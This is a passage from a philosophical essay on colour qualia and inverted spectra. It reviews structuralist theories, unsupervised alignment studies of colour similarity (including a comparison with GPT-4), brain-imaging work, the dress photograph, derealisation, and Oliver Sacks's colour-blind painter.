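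Relativists compare colour with motion. A tomato in a train passenger's lunchbox is at rest relative to the passenger and moving relative to someone watching from the platform, and neither person is mistaken. Relativists say that the tomato may likewise be red for Nonvert and green for Invert, usually on the grounds that it tends to produce different experiences in each. Shoemaker objects that if everyone's colours were inverted overnight, grass would not have turned red by morning. The objection is clearer still if people are inverted one at a time, since the grass would then have to acquire a new colour for each of them in turn.

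Kalderon (2007) argues in *The Multiply Qualitative* that colours are independent of perceivers, but that an object can have more than one. A perceiver's visual system selects which of the object's colours they can see. In an illustration Kalderon borrows from H. H. Price, someone moves his hand left to pick up one bun or right to pick up another. The movement determines which bun he gets but creates neither. Animals with four types of cone might thus see colours that tomatoes really have but people cannot see.

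The theory suits Invert less well than it suits perceivers who sort things differently. She and Nonvert group the same fruits together, so any surface that has the colour one of them sees also has the colour the other sees. Shoemaker raises the closely related problem that two visual systems might select exactly the same surfaces and yet have different experiences of them. There would then seem to be one colour that looks two ways. Kalderon considers whether a single colour could have several qualitative natures. Shoemaker objects that the theory could then no longer explain how a thing looks by its colour, which was the theory's main attraction.

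Shoemaker himself answers that experiences represent other properties besides colours. The tomato is red, and both perceivers see that it is. It also has one *appearance property* that Nonvert's experience represents and another that Invert's represents. In 1994 he held that having such a property consists in currently producing an experience with a certain quale in a viewer. This implied that the tomato loses the property when everyone looks away, and he later preferred to speak of dispositions to produce such experiences. Michael Thau goes further, holding that experience represents only appearance properties and that people form beliefs about colours based on them.

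Other philosophers, including David Chalmers, say that both experiences represent redness but present it differently, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both present Venus. This view doesn't require the tomato to have extra properties. But each of those names picks out Venus by a different property, and the tomato's redness has no comparable property that distinguishes how it appears to Invert. If the two ways of presenting redness differ only in how they feel, they don't explain why the experiences feel different.

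The same complaint applies to Shoemaker's original account of appearance properties and to relativism in its usual form. Both define what the tomato is like for a perceiver by the quality of the experience it produces, so they cannot also explain that quality by what the tomato is like. A representationalist who wants to explain felt quality wholly by the perceived world does better to say that Invert is in error, or that the tomato has several colours, despite the drawbacks. Another option is to deny that the case is possible, as Kalderon and Hilbert did in 2000 when they tried to explain how colour experiences feel by the colours they represent.

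### What would settle the matter

Better measurements of human colour space could show whether any exchange of colours would preserve nearly all the similarities that people report. That would help us judge how easily a person with inverted colours could pass as normal. It would not show whether her colours felt different, because the measurements record only relations among colours, which a successful exchange would leave intact.

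Block thinks we do not know whether anyone is inverted. The usual reply is that people are built alike, and that similar brains are good evidence of similar experiences. This is a reasonable default, and it also suggests where to look for exceptions, since a man with swapped pigments would be built differently in a relevant respect. Finding such a man would confirm Nida-Rümelin's prediction about eyes, but he could not say whether tomatoes looked unusual to him, because he would have nothing to compare his experience with.

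An adult whose pigments were swapped could, at least at first, compare how colours looked before and after. If he still reported many years later that strawberries looked the way limes once did, that would count against the idea that the qualities of experience depend on use. If he reported that everything looked normal again, either his colour experience or his memories might have changed, and he could not tell which.

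A person with swapped pigments in only one eye could compare how things look through each eye without relying on memory. Malebranche wrote of people who see an object as yellow with one eye and as green or blue with the other. Suppose someone had been born with such a difference, and red things had always put the channels from her two eyes into opposite states. If felt quality depends on the internal state alone, a tomato should look different when she closes one eye and then the other. If it depends on what the state has tracked throughout her life, the tomato should look the same through both eyes, because both states have always tracked red. An inherited swap would normally affect both eyes, so there may never be such a person. Even if she existed and reported seeing the same red with both eyes, physiologists would have to check whether her brain had learned to reverse the signals from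 one eye before her report could decide between the two views.

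## What measurements show about whether people share qualities

Nobody has found a person with swapped pigments in only one eye, but researchers can ask anyone how alike two colours look. The answers reveal only relations among colours, but they could still show that two people share a quality if *structuralism* is true. Structuralists hold that a quality's similarities to and differences from other qualities make it the quality it is. If they are right, measuring all these relations would also measure the qualities.

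### Qualities as places in a pattern

In *Qualities and Consciousness*, David Rosenthal (2023) bases a theory of this kind on what perceivers can tell apart. An experimenter can make two coloured stimuli more and more alike until a person can barely distinguish them. The remaining difference is a *just noticeable difference*. With enough of these small steps, the experimenter can map all the colours the person can discriminate in a quality space, whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. People discriminate colours by being in different states, so Rosenthal takes the same map to describe those states, with each mental quality defined by its place relative to the others.

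On Rosenthal's account, mental qualities need not be conscious. He describes an experiment by Diana Raffman in which people looked at pairs of coloured patches. In some pairs, the patches differed by less than anyone could consciously notice. When a person judged two patches the same, she adjusted the hue of a disc to match them. The settings followed the gradual change in wavelength from pair to pair, even within pairs that people had judged the same. Rosenthal infers that the patches in these pairs differed in quality for people who were unaware of the difference. Someone who uses "quale" for a felt quality can accept the finding and reply that a difference nobody feels is not a difference in qualia. If so, a test of what people can discriminate may measure more than how things feel.

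Supporters of *neurophenomenal structuralism* expect brain states to resemble one another in the same pattern as experiences do, as Paßler and Doerig (2024) explain in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*. Blue looks more like purple than like orange, so the brain states involved in seeing blue and purple should be more alike than those involved in seeing blue and orange. If they are right, researchers can look for the brain basis of a quality by looking for a matching pattern among brain states.

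### From ratings to a space

To measure how similar colours look, researchers might ask people whether purple or orange looks more like blue, or ask them to rate how different two colours look. *Multidimensional scaling* then turns the answers into a map, with similar colours close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Hues form a ring on this map. Wavelengths of light form a line, so the ring is a fact about perceivers that can't be derived from the physics of light.

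Researchers have also mapped other senses, arranging musical pitches on a helix and tastes in a tetrahedron. Smell has been harder to map. In 1916 Hans Henning proposed a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He and two collaborators had chosen the six during a walk through a botanical garden, and he then asked people to line up unlabelled odours by similarity. A critic objected in 1927 that no statistical test supported the choice of six. Researchers now have better methods but still disagree about how many dimensions the space of smells has, so it is too early to say whether people share it.

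Paßler and Doerig stress that all such maps are built from people's reports, which are used because nobody else can inspect their experiences. A person may rate pink and red as similar partly because she knows that pink is a pale red. Her map is therefore evidence about how the colours look to her only if her ratings depend mainly on how they look.

### Matching two people without labels

*Unsupervised alignment* tests whether two people's colour experiences correspond without assuming in advance that they do. Researchers remove the colour names from both people's ratings of how different pairs of colours look, and look for the best match between the two patterns. They then restore the names to see which colours were matched. Simply checking whether pairs that look very different to one person also look very different to the other would assume that their experiences of the same stimulus,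 such as a red one, correspond.

One version of this method is *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport*. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be how different colours *i* and *j* look to one person, and *D*′ₖₗ how different colours *k* and *l* look to the other. Let Γᵢₖ be the extent to which the method matches colour *i* with colour *k*. The best match is the Γ that minimises

∑ᵢⱼₖₗ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

With *n* colours, each colour on one side has a weight of 1/*n* to share among the colours on the other side, each of which must receive a total of 1/*n*. The sum grows when the method matches two colours that look very different to one person with two that look nearly the same to the other.

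Suppose a man and a woman both rate red and orange as differing by 1, red and blue by 2, and orange and blue by 2.5. Three colours have only six one-to-one matchings, so we can calculate the sum for each. The right-hand column shows the sums if orange and blue differ by 2 instead.

| Matching | Distances 1, 2 and 2.5 | Distances 1, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour with itself | 0 | 0 |
| Red and orange exchanged | 0.11 | 0 |
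| Orange and blue exchanged | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Red and blue exchanged | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| All three moved round, in either direction | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Because the distances 1, 2 and 2.5 all differ, only one matching is perfect. The method could also detect a swap. If the woman had rated red and blue as 2.5 apart and orange and blue as 2 apart, the best match would pair her red with the man's orange. A tomato would then occupy the same place in her pattern as a satsuma does in his.

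Red and orange are 1 apart and each is 2 from blue, so swapping red and orange leaves every distance unchanged. The ratings therefore cannot show whether the woman's red corresponds to the man's red or to his orange.

Johannes Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, describes this kind of ambiguity in general terms. Kleiner imagines people labelling their experiences in a way that respects the relations among them, such as similarity. An *automorphism* is a relabelling that leaves all those relations intact, and a space's automorphisms form its symmetry group. For distances 1, 2 and 2.5, the group contains only the relabelling that changes nothing. For distances 1, 2 and 2, it also contains the one that swaps red and orange, so other people can tell only that the woman's word "red" stands for one of two qualities. Kleiner suggests that experiences whose labels have no such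 alternative could be accessible to ordinary science.

The example with two equal distances also counts against Rosenthal's view that no quality space could be symmetrical. He thinks a creature with such a space couldn't distinguish the stimuli on one side of the axis from those on the other. But red and orange have matching places in this example, as the corners of an equilateral triangle do, and are still 1 apart, so a perceiver who saw them side by side could tell them apart.

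Even a unique match identifies the woman's red with the man's only if we assume, as Kleiner does in discussing colour, that everyone in the group has the same set of possible colour experiences. Without that assumption, her three colours could have qualities that he has never experienced, as long as they were 1, 2 and 2.5 apart. The ratings do not show that structuralists are right to say this describes no real difference.

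*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers in this field appeal to the Yoneda lemma. This mathematical theorem implies, roughly, that an object's relations to all other objects fully characterise it. It offers limited help here because it takes for granted which of the other objects is which, and someone comparing two people's experiences does not know that at the start.

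### Ninety-three colours

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 93 colours. They analysed ratings from 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 with a colour deficiency, mostly red-green, all recruited online. Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked on an eight-point scale. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which include each colour paired with itself, so the researchers pooled ratings within groups of 128 people and compared one group with another. They did this for 20 random pairs of groups for each kind of comparison.

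With 93 colours, the number of one-to-one matchings has 145 digits, so no computer could try them all. The researchers instead ran the search 200 times from different starting points and kept the result with the least mismatch. The table shows how often the same colour in the other group was a colour's best match, or among its best three or five matches.

| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
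|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with normal colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two groups with a colour deficiency | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One group of each kind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The results for people with normal vision are impressive because the method had no information about which colour was which. They also suggest that no large rearrangement of these colours preserves the similarities nearly as well as the original arrangement. If one did, the method should sometimes have produced it. This supports the earlier arguments that human colour space is too irregular for a perfect inversion.

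Groups with and without a colour deficiency gave fairly similar ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.66, so the figure of 3.8 per cent does not mean that 96 per cent of colours look different to people with a deficiency. But reds and greens lie close together in the pattern for people with a deficiency, and a local difference like this can disrupt the match for the entire pattern. In the researchers' simulations, pairs of patterns with correlations of about 0.7 had matches ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

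The colour-deficient buyer is also a hard case for strict structuralists, who hold that a colour is what it is because of all its relations to other colours. The philosopher Keith Allen points out in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a difference in one place changes relations throughout the structure. On the strict view, then, a buyer who sees reds and greens as similar cannot share even the other buyer's blue. That seems too strong, because his trouble with tomatoes is no obvious reason to think that the sky looks different to him. A structuralist could say instead that two blues with nearly the same relations are nearly the same quality. That is more plausible, but it makes sharing a quality a matter of degree, and structuralists would have to say which relations count most.

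Kawakita and colleagues treat a matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and Hendren and colleagues agree. Kawakita and colleagues do not claim to have shown that people's reds are the same. Hendren and colleagues defend integrated information theory, on which every quality is a structure within a single experience, whatever other experiences it resembles. On that theory, comparisons among colours can limit what someone's red could be like but cannot directly establish what it is like.

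Pooling ratings can also hide individual differences. If a handful of people in a group of 128 had rearranged colours, their ratings would hardly affect the average. In a University of Tokyo statement, the team said they could not draw any conclusions about individual differences. They estimate that matching one person with another would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, used fewer colours (58) and fitted a separate three-dimensional space to each person's judgements. A person's own space predicted judgements left out of the fitting significantly better than the alternative they tested. This suggests that some differences among individuals are more than noise.

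### Children's colours

In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) found that children's pattern of colour similarities resembled that of adults, though young children should not yet have this pattern if people learn it from their language or schooling. They tested adults and children from the age of three, using nine colours and a four-point scale with a simple visual display, so that children did not have to describe what they saw. Parts of the pattern seemed to change with age, such as how children distinguished warm colours from cool ones. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Moriguchi presents the task as a new way to investigate conscious experience in young children.

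Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, dispute both the changes and the description. They simulated children by adding noise to the adults' ratings. They replaced 20 per cent of the answers with random ones for a three-year-old and 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old, and made the remaining answers less steady. The simulated children showed the same changes with age as the real ones. This happens because the scale is short. When a pair's true rating is near the bottom, careless answers can raise it much more than they can lower it, so the average goes up. This is a convincing reason to doubt that colours come to look different between three and twelve, but it doesn't challenge the broad resemblance between children and adults.

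Their other criticism applies to all studies of this kind. For decades, researchers had collected colour similarity ratings from adults and children and described the results as colour appearance. Bosten and Franklin say that simple models of early signals in the visual system account well for such ratings, so the ratings cannot isolate anything specific to qualia. They are right that we cannot tell from a rating which stage of processing produced it. But early signals could affect ratings *by* affecting how colours look, so the criticism does not show that the ratings measure something other than how colours look.

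### A match from a language model

Comparing people with GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, produced an awkward result. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) gave a March 2023 version of the model the standard computer codes for the same 93 colours and asked it to rate the similarity of every pair. When they aligned its ratings with the average ratings of the 426 people with normal colour vision, 91.4 per cent of the colours matched correctly. The older GPT-3.5 reached 11.8 per cent and LAB, a standard mathematical model of colour, reached 4.3 per cent, although LAB's distances correlated better with people's ratings than GPT-3.5's ratings did.

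GPT-4's score does not show that its ratings were closer to people's than people's ratings were to each other's, because the researchers compared it with an average over all 426 people, which contains less noise than the groups of 128 that reached 51 per cent. The result also does not show that text alone is enough to produce the pattern. GPT-4 received only text in this test, but the researchers mention training on images as one possible reason it did better than GPT-3.5. In a further test that used patches of colour instead of codes, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images matched people slightly less well.

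Kawakita and colleagues warn that matching ratings are not enough to show shared experience, since they do not think that a language model has colour experiences just because its ratings match people's. Allen makes the same point. A structuralist can answer that the theory concerns relations among experiences, so ratings from something without experiences do not describe any qualities. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (Oizumi, Lim and Kanai, 2026) similarly limits its structural theory to systems that we have other grounds to consider conscious. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that similarity ratings alone can never establish that two beings share a quality, because we must already assume that both have experiences, as we do when we compare how tomatoes look to two shoppers.

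If a model can produce the right pattern from what people have written about colour, perhaps people also rate colours from what they have learned instead of from how the colours look. The colour-deficient participants' ratings are good evidence against this. They put reds close to greens, even though these participants have heard all their lives that red and green are very different. Words may also miss much of what people see. In *The similarity structures between visual judgment and verbal description align*, Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024) found that people's visual judgements and verbal descriptions matched in broad categories but not item by item.

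### Shared responses in the brain

Someone who thinks qualities depend on the brain will want to compare brains directly. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people looking at shades of red, green and yellow. They could then use the patterns they found to predict, from brain activity alone, which colour a person was looking at. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others*, Jenny Bosten, who criticised the children's study, calls the suggestion that brain cells are biased towards particular colours new and surprising.

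The result is most informative for a physicalist who identifies each quality with a brain state. On that view, similar responses to red are good evidence of similar experiences of red, at least within the precision of the measurements. The method might help to find one of Nida-Rümelin's pseudonormal men, since his brain could respond to a tomato as other people's brains respond to a lime. But if the quality could differ while the brain state stayed the same, the recordings would not detect the difference. Bartels accepts that the recordings cannot show how it feels to see red.

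Researchers may also detect a brain pattern that plays no part in what a person sees. Paßler and Doerig illustrate this with Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand looks like Winston Churchill only by accident. They argue that a brain pattern is a good candidate for the basis of a quality only if later stages of processing use it, so that it shapes what people report. Predicting a colour from a brain scan does not show that the brain uses the same differences the scientists used.

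Researchers have also matched brain activity without labels. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations of natural scenes*, found that responses to natural scenes have a common structure across individuals, both in humans and in mice. Oizumi and colleagues try to predict which parts of such a structure people will share. When an image moves across the eye, for example, activity in the early visual areas shifts with it. If people's brains respond to such changes in the same systematic way, the researchers expect those people to share the overall layout of continuously varying features, such as position or hue. They expect the relations among things people recognise, such as cats and dogs, to depend on what each person has learned. These predictions assume that the structure of experience mirrors that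 of brain activity, so confirming them would not settle whether structure is all there is to a quality.

### One stimulus, different appearances

Two people could be capable of exactly the same colour experiences and still see different colours when they look at the same thing. In 2015 a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. Rosa Lafer-Sousa and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people that year, and 57 per cent described the dress as blue and black (its actual colours), 30 per cent as white and gold, and 11 per cent as blue and brown.

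Bartels attributes the disagreement to how the brain corrects for lighting. The photograph gives few clues about the light, so a viewer may see either a white dress in bluish shadow or a blue dress in bright, yellowish light. Hirano, Sawayama and colleagues (2026), in *How does the dimensionality of chromatic distribution affect individual differences in color perception?*, also attribute such large differences to ambiguity.

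The photograph of the dress is good evidence that one image can look very different to people with normal colour vision, but it gives little support to the idea that each person has private colours. The two groups openly disagree about the colours, and each seems to see a different material under a different light. A representationalist can therefore easily explain the difference in quality by the difference in the scene they seem to see. If structure does not fix quality, the photograph does not show whether two people who both see white and gold see them alike.

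People also disagree about plain coloured lights. Asked to choose a green that is neither bluish nor yellowish, people with normal colour vision pick wavelengths anywhere from about 490 to 520 nanometres. If one person chooses 500 and another 515, a light of 510 nanometres will look slightly yellowish to the first and slightly bluish to the second. They may never notice, because both call it green and both can easily tell green things from yellow ones.

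This is probably the best evidence that small differences in colour quality are common. A match between group averages could easily hide these differences, because two people's colours can have the same structure even if a given light falls at a slightly different point in each. The structure would also be the same if the pure green that one person sees at 500 nanometres felt nothing like the pure green that the other sees at 515. The evidence for a difference at 510 assumes that both people mean the same thing by "bluish" and "yellowish". They learned the words from the same sorts of things, but someone who takes inversion seriously will not accept that as enough to show a shared meaning.

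Some differences in smell are larger and have a known bodily cause. Androstenone is a steroid in human sweat and in the saliva of boars. It smells like stale urine to some people and sweet or flowery to others, and many cannot smell it at all. In 2007 Andreas Keller, Hiroaki Matsunami and colleagues tested nearly 400 people and traced part of this variation to OR7D4, the gene for one smell receptor. People with two copies of the fully working version tended to find the smell stronger and more unpleasant than people with a common variant whose receptor responds poorly.

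It would be hard to explain all of this by differences in what people like. Someone who compares androstenone with urine and someone who compares it with flowers put it in different places among smells, so even a structuralist should say that it has a different quality for each. But ratings of unpleasantness also reflect a person's reaction to a smell, and Dennett's cauliflower example shows how hard it can be to separate that reaction from the smell's quality. The gene explains only part of the variation, and it cannot show whether two people who both find androstenone flowery have the same experience.

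### Six days of blue tomatoes

Rick Grush and colleagues came close to carrying out the early stages of Block's imagined inversion in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum* (2015). Two people wore goggles that showed them live video with every hue rotated by 120 degrees, so red things looked blue, green things looked red and blue things looked green. One person wore the goggles for several hours a day for a week. The other wore them continuously for six days and saw nothing in its normal colours during that time.

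At first both wearers lost *colour constancy*, the tendency of things to keep the same apparent colour as the lighting changes. It came back as they adapted, but they reported no return of the old colours, and tomatoes still looked blue to them at the end. This counts against theories on which a few days of looking, reaching and moving about in the new colours should restore the old ones. It counts less strongly against a theory on which that would take years, and two wearers are too few to support firm conclusions about people in general.

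A structuralist can accept the result, because the goggles left the wearers' range of colours much as it was and changed which colour each object appeared to have. A tomato therefore took the place of blue among the things they could see and remember. The wearers noticed the change at once, so the goggles did not produce an undetectable inversion. Someone who thinks that quality is separate from structure will add that "still blue" is a comparison with memory. That comparison spans six days, so it is more trustworthy than Chase's memory of coffee from six years before, but it is evidence only about each wearer's own colours.

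## Whether the experienced world and its sensory qualities can change separately

One person who wore Rick Grush's goggles saw blue tomatoes for six days, but presumably still saw them as food. Perhaps the reverse can also happen, and a thing can lose its familiar role in a person's life while its colour stays the same. The main views of qualia lead to different expectations about whether such separate changes are possible, and about whether an experience could lack an owner or have no qualities at all.

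| View | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt qualities are intrinsic to experience | A quality can stay the same while a thing's significance changes, and the other way round | Qualities that shift every time significance does, even under careful testing |
| Felt quality is representational content | Any felt difference goes with a difference in what the senses, images or feelings represent | Two experiences that feel different but represent exactly the same things in the same way |
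| Qualities are abstractions from a meaningful world | New significance changes how a thing looks or sounds, and losing a quality changes what things mean | A look or sound that stays exactly the same while its meaning changes completely |
| Every experience has for-me-ness | Conscious states are always given to someone, and always have some further content | A conscious state that is given to no one, or one with no content |

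The view that qualities are intrinsic is the hardest to test, because Block and others say only that quality and significance *can* change separately. Even if the two always changed together, that might be only because of how brains work.

### Two people listening to the news

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listening to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but only Jacques learns of a strike or a resignation. Ratcliffe endorses the example and says that Jack experiences a string of sounds, while Jacques experiences meaningful sentences. Strawson thinks that understanding is a distinct kind of experience, as seeing and hearing are, and that no collection of sensations and images constitutes it.

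If Strawson is right, Jack and Jacques could have all the same sensory qualities while the broadcast presents far more of the world to Jacques. They would still differ in phenomenal character, because Jacques would have an experience of understanding that Jack lacks. So the example could show that two people's worlds can differ without a difference in sensory qualities, but it doesn't show that they can differ without a difference in qualia in the broadest sense.

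In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye rejects Strawson's account. People who understand what they read or hear often have an inner voice, with stress and intonation, and they may feel tense, bored or angry at what they learn. Tye thinks that without this voice, these feelings and the sensations of reading or hearing, no felt quality would remain. On Tye's account, Jacques's experience has more sensory and emotional qualities than Jack's, but no special quality of understanding.

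Nobody can carry out this subtraction, but we can keep the sounds fixed and change only the meaning. Suppose the seller at the stall says, "The last box went to the bank." The buyer pictures a picnic by the river, then realizes he means the bank across the street. The sounds she heard are the same, in a language she knows, and if her inner voice repeats the sentence, it uses the same words. Terence Horgan and John Tienson used ambiguous sentences this way in 2002, with examples such as "Visiting relatives can be boring". Tye can reply that the buyer's images changed from water to a counter. That is plausible here, but many people will notice both meanings of the sentence about relatives without picturing anything, and Tye would then have to say that the shift itself doesn't feel like anything.

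Other philosophers think that hearing itself represents meaning, as it represents pitch and loudness. Susanna Siegel and Tim Bayne have defended this view, and Nes supports their argument in *On What We Experience When We Hear People Speak* by comparing fluent listening with seeing an object as a cup or a person as sad. If they are right, Jack and Jacques hear the broadcast differently, and what it means to Jacques is part of how it sounds to him.

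O'Callaghan (2011), in *Against hearing meanings*, agrees that the two listeners probably differ in what they hear, but denies that the difference is one of meaning. "Pole" and "poll" mean different things and sound the same. If people heard meanings, hearing one word should differ from hearing the other, but O'Callaghan argues that auditory experience does not distinguish meanings unless the sounds differ. He proposes that a fluent listener like Jacques instead hears other features of the language, such as where one French word stops and the next begins.

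*Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (Robert Remez and colleagues, 1981) reports an experiment that supports O'Callaghan's alternative. The researchers replaced a spoken sentence with three whistling tones that followed its main frequencies. Most listeners who knew nothing about the recording heard electronic noises, but many of those who expected speech could make out the words. The same sounds can therefore come to seem organized in a new way. Jack and Jacques probably differ in this way too, so they are a poor example of two people with the same sensory experience. The sentence about the bank is a better example because its words and their boundaries are the same on both readings.

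*A Skeptical Approach to the Audibility of Semantic Properties* (Di Bona, 2022) argues that nobody has yet produced a sound argument that meanings are audible, and that neither the Stroop effect nor semantic satiation shows that meanings are perceptible. In the Stroop effect, people are slow to say that the word "green" is printed in red, because they cannot help reading it. In semantic satiation, a word repeated many times seems to lose its meaning, much as still things seem to drift after someone has watched a moving pattern for a long time. The paper seems right about the Stroop effect, since a quick, involuntary judgement made after seeing the word could interfere just as much.

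Satiation also offers a small test of whether a word can lose its meaning while its appearance stays the same. In *The the the the induction of jamais vu in the laboratory*, Chris Moulin and colleagues (2021) asked 94 students to write the same word repeatedly. About 70 per cent stopped at least once because the word felt strange, usually after about a minute. Some said it had lost its meaning, and some said it no longer *looked* right. The letters on the page had not changed, so the loss of meaning may have altered how the word looked, as Merleau-Ponty would have expected. But staring at the same few letters for a minute could make them look odd for other reasons, and students who said the word looked wrong may only have doubted its spelling.

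### Surroundings that seem unreal

In *derealisation*, a person's surroundings as a whole seem unreal, dreamlike or lifeless. Psychiatrists distinguish it from *depersonalisation*, in which people feel detached from their own thoughts, feelings or body, although the two often occur together. For a diagnosis, the American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5* (2013) requires that patients can still tell what is real. A patient at the market might say the tomatoes looked like stage props, but she would know they were real tomatoes.

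Ratcliffe notes that the psychiatric literature contains many accounts of people for whom everything seems to have lost its function, so that things look distant and no longer draw them to act. One well-known account comes from a young woman, Renee, whose psychoanalyst, Marguerite Sechehaye, published Renee's memoir as *Autobiography of a Schizophrenic Girl* (1951). When Renee looked at a chair or a jug, she no longer saw it as something for sitting on or for holding milk. It seemed to her a mere thing, without a name or a use, and it seemed alive.

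Ratcliffe uses such accounts to argue against the idea that people only *judge* what things are for, with no effect on their experience. If patients' experience changes when they lose the sense of what a jug is for, that sense was probably part of their experience before. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish whether the jug's colour looked the same throughout.

In *Feelings of Being* (2008), Ratcliffe explains the change by what he calls *existential feelings*, such as feeling at home in the world, cut off from it or not quite there. These are bodily feelings, but people seldom attend to them as such. Someone who touches a cold window usually notices the window, though she does so through feelings in her fingers. Ratcliffe thinks a person likewise experiences the whole world through bodily feelings, and when these change, the world seems different.

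On this account, derealisation changes the qualities of experience as well as the experienced world. The jug may look as blue as it did last week, but the patient's body feels different, and bodily feelings have qualities too. Ratcliffe's explanation therefore fits the phenomenologists' picture better than it fits the idea that significance varies by itself.

Many patients also report changes in how things look and sound. The *DSM-5* lists blurred or unusually sharp vision, flattened or exaggerated depth, objects that appear larger or smaller than they are, and voices that seem muted or too loud. The Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale, which Mauricio Sierra and German Berrios published in 2000, includes items on whether what people see looks flat or lifeless, like a picture, and whether familiar voices sound remote. Another of its 29 items covers whether smells have stopped being pleasant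 or unpleasant. Renee wrote of blinding light and of surfaces as smooth as metal.

These reports are hard to interpret because "flat", "grey" and "lifeless" are also ordinary words for a mood. Patients also often qualify their descriptions with phrases such as "it was as if". Guillot, drawing on work by Alexandre Billon, takes these phrases as evidence that depersonalised patients have lost an impression rather than acquired a false belief. That is convincing, but patients who say "as if" are also warning us not to take their descriptions literally. And anyone who says that the world looks flatter than it used to is relying on memory, as Dennett's coffee tasters did.

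Emanuel Bubl and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing Gray When Feeling Blue?*, recorded electrical responses from the retinas of 40 people with major depression and 40 healthy people as they looked at chequered patterns. The responses increased less with contrast in the depressed patients. This is limited evidence about derealisation, because depression is a different condition and a retinal response is not itself a visual experience. Still, a patient who says that the world has gone grey may be describing a change in her vision as well as her mood.

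A better test would ask patients to match colours, contrasts and loudness during an episode of derealisation and again after it had passed. If their settings stayed the same while the world lost and regained its significance for them, that would be good evidence that these qualities do not depend on significance. It would not be conclusive, because a patient matching two patches has to ignore everything about them except their colour, and Merleau-Ponty thought that this way of looking creates a new object. We currently know that patients can lose much of a thing's significance while still recognizing it and being able to say what colour it is, but we don't know whether it looks exactly the same to them.

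### The painter who lost colour

Early in 1987, an artist wrote to the neurologist Oliver Sacks that he had lost all colour perception in a car accident some months before. Sacks and the ophthalmologist Robert Wasserman described the case in *The New York Review of Books* that November, and Sacks retold it in *An Anthropologist on Mars* (1995). Mr I., as Sacks called him, was a successful abstract painter of 65 who could give the catalogue number of a shade from memory. After the accident, his studio, hung with bright canvases, looked grey to him.

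He could hardly bear how people looked. The online magazine JHOM reprints a passage from the book in which people resemble "animated gray statues" to him, and he finds his wife's flesh, and his own in the mirror, repellent. He could no longer tell clouds from the blue sky around them, and he recognized flowers by their shape and smell.

Meals were worse for Mr I., who shut his eyes to eat and came to prefer foods that were already black or white, such as olives and yogurt, as Haber recounts in *Color Blindness and Insight*. Shutting his eyes did not help much, since the tomato he pictured was as black as the one on his plate, according to Sacks and Wasserman. In *The case of the colour-blind painter*, an interview recorded in 2011, Sacks says that Mr I. could not imagine or remember colours, and that even the zigzags he saw during migraines had turned black and white. He also had to keep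 the jars on the table in fixed places, or he might mistake mustard for mayonnaise.

At first Mr I. could not see how to go on working. He tried painting in colour, but friends who came to the studio saw only random patches. When Sacks photographed the canvases in black and white, flowers appeared, because Mr I. had got the forms right and the colours wrong. He then gave up colour, and to show visitors what he saw, he partitioned off a small room and painted the walls, the table and the food on it in leaden tones.

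This story may not be fully reliable. Horgan (2025), in *Oliver Sacks Fudged Facts. Does That Bother Me?*, summarizes a *New Yorker* article in which Rachel Aviv used Sacks's private journals and other evidence to show that he had invented details about patients in his earlier books. Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks* gives the example of Rebecca, who recovers from her grief and joins a theatre group in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985) but does neither in Sacks's notes. Aviv holds that Sacks kept to the facts from *An Anthropologist on Mars* onward, which covers the later version of the painter's story but not the 1987 article.

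Other people also examined Mr I. According to excerpts from the book on the website book excerptise, he sorted yarns of 33 colours into four piles. The piles made no sense as colours, but black-and-white photographs showed that he had sorted the yarns correctly from light to dark. The neurophysiologist Semir Zeki, who had found cells specialized for colour in the brains of monkeys, joined Sacks, Wasserman and a colleague to test him further. They concluded that the damage lay in small areas beyond the primary visual cortex. The loss of colour is therefore well supported, but the most eloquent remarks in the story, such as the painter's comparison of a sunrise to a nuclear explosion, deserve more caution.

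Much of Mr I.'s world stayed the same after the accident. He still saw his wife as his wife, the studio as the place where he worked, and mustard as mustard once he had found it. But these things now attracted or repelled him differently, and what he could do with them had changed.

Some of Mr I.'s trouble came from distinctions he could no longer make. Red and green peppers both looked black, so he could not choose between them by eye. C. I. Lewis claimed that replacing one quale by another would affect no human interest, provided its relations to everything else stayed intact. Mr I.'s loss does not refute this, because he lost the relations among colours too. But his wife's appearance appalled him even though he had no difficulty recognizing her, which is hard to explain by a lost distinction. The way she looked seems to have mattered to him in itself, contrary to the idea that qualities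 make no difference to a person's life.

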